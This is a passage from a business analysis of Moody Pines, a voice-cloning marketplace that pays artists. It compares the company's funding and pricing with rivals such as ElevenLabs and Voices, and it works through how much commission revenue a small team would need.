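Moody Pines is looking for these customers with far less money than other voice companies have. Fish Audio, which makes AI voices, raised $52 million in seed funding in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Fish Audio makes a splash after raising $52M seed funding*, 2026). Nuance Labs, founded by former Apple researchers, raised $50 million in September for a model that handles both sides of a conversation at once (Schlosser, *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*, 2026).

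Smaller rounds were common too, but often for different products. Dina's *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* (2026) reports that the round brought Modulate's total funding to $60 million. Its software monitors calls for fraud, harassment and synthetic voices. VoicePatrol, which moderates voice chat in games, raised €3 million, according to The Recursive's *Romanian-Founded VoicePatrol Raises €3M* (2026). That is six times the most that S20 usually invests, though Moody Pines' two American funds could have brought the Moody Pines round to a similar size.

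ElevenLabs is much larger. It raised $500 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion, and later investors brought the round to more than $550 million. In September, its employees sold $300 million of their shares at a valuation of $22 billion, according to Sacra, but the company received none of that money. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing subscriptions and contracts, passed $500 million in May, up from $350 million at the end of 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*.

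At those yearly rates, ElevenLabs would have taken in roughly $175 million to $250 million over the six months in which it paid voice owners $11 million. Their share was therefore roughly 4% to 6% of revenue, not far above the 3.6% in the Ethovox agreement, although ElevenLabs also earns money from products that don't use their voices. The royalties are a cost of ElevenLabs' much larger software business, whereas a company that relies on commission would need the marketplace itself to make money.

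### Why a buyer might still choose a specialist

Gola of S20 expects specialised companies to find a place in the market alongside ElevenLabs, which seems reasonable because large customers may want a voice that nobody else can use. In Voices' *AMPLIFIED 2026* (2026), 77% of business decision-makers wanted exclusive AI voice rights. Voices sells such rights, so it has an interest in that result, but the preference makes sense. A carmaker that spends years getting drivers used to a voice won't want to hear it in another carmaker's ads, which could happen if the voice came from an open library, where any customer can choose the same clone.

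Exclusive licences suit a catalogue of several dozen voices much better than a mass marketplace. They also make the artist's approval less of a nuisance, because one large contract can justify a few days of negotiation. But the artist should charge a lot for exclusivity, since it may stop her from selling the clone, or even her own sessions, to the customer's rivals.

A buyer with a reputation to protect may also pay more for complete paperwork. Performers' trust could help the company recruit people who would never upload their voices to ElevenLabs, including some of the 38% in the British survey who want proper controls. Better acting would be the most valuable advantage, if the company's unreleased tools can produce it.

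None of these advantages is unique to Moody Pines. ElevenLabs already offers consented clones, and its Iconic Marketplace lets rights holders approve each use. Voices is probably the closer rival because, like Moody Pines, it sells both custom licences for cloned voices and speech data for training. It has a far larger pool of actors to search and says it has paid talent more than $200 million. It has also run an event with BMW on creating distinctive brand voices, so it is already talking to the kind of customer a specialist would want.

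Moody Pines could offer better terms than Voices, but a large customer will also ask whether the company will still exist in three years, especially after Lovo's recent bankruptcy. Each custom contract would also take up the team's time, and Podsiadło has called the team's size the company's main constraint.

Competitors' low prices are another problem. Boson AI, which has raised $70 million, says its voice models cost a tenth as much as competitors' models (Herrera, 2026, *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta*). Speechmatics, which also sells speech technology, says synthetic speech sells for anything from a few dollars per million characters to more than $10 per hour of audio. ElevenLabs' old default royalty works out at $30 per million characters. At that rate, the artist's share alone would be several times the price of the cheapest synthetic speech, and the company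 would still have to pay for servers.

A marketplace that pays artists cannot beat AI voices that no one owns on price. It has to sell to customers who care little about the price per character, such as an advertiser spending millions on airtime, but those customers can also afford to hire the actor in person.

### How many licences would keep a small team employed?

Moody Pines hasn't announced a commission, so a worked example needs several assumptions. Suppose the company has eight employees and spends $1 million a year on salaries, computing, lawyers and everything else. Suppose it keeps 20% of what customers pay for licences, passes the other 80% to the artists, and has no other income. The sales it needs are then

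licence sales = yearly cost ÷ commission = $1,000,000 ÷ 0.20 = $5,000,000

With 50 voices, each would have to bring in $100,000 a year, of which the artist would receive $80,000. The table shows how the required revenue per voice changes with the commission and the number of voices, assuming costs of $1 million.

| Assumed commission | Licence sales needed per year | Sales per voice, 50 voices | Sales per voice, 500 voices |
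|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $5 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 40% | $2.5 million | $50,000 | $5,000 |

If an average licence cost $500, the company would need to sell 10,000 a year, or about four a week for each of 50 artists. An artist could easily answer that many requests, so the veto wouldn't be the obstacle. At $5,000 per licence, each artist would need only 20 a year.

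Demand is a much bigger worry. Carroll's clones earn her about $27,000 a year each, a third of the $80,000 that artists in the example would have to average. The average voice owner on ElevenLabs earns around $2,100 a year at the latest pace. Fifty voices could plausibly support the company only if large brands signed contracts for most of them.

With 500 voices and a 20% commission, each artist would have to earn $8,000 a year. That is still nearly four times the ElevenLabs average, but much more plausible for a catalogue of professionals. Moody Pines added several dozen voices in about five months. If that means 50, reaching 500 at the same pace would take almost four more years. Hiring more people would speed this up, but it would also raise the $1 million that the commission has to cover.

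The investors need Moody Pines to do much more than cover its costs. If a buyer valued the company at ten times its yearly revenue, which is also an assumption, it would need $10 million a year in commission to be worth $100 million. At a 20% commission, that would require $50 million a year in licence sales, more than twice what ElevenLabs has paid its voice owners since 2024.

Corpus sales could make the early years easier. If they brought in $600,000 a year after the performers' fees, commission would have to cover only the remaining $400,000, and the 50 voices would need to sell $40,000 of licences each instead of $100,000. If the company made a new corpus every year at a cost of $218,000, it would need about 17 sales a year at the invented price of $50,000. Finding 17 laboratories would be hard, but it may be easier than finding enough carmakers to license 50 voices. The company would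 then get most of its income from corpora, the product over which its artists have the least control.
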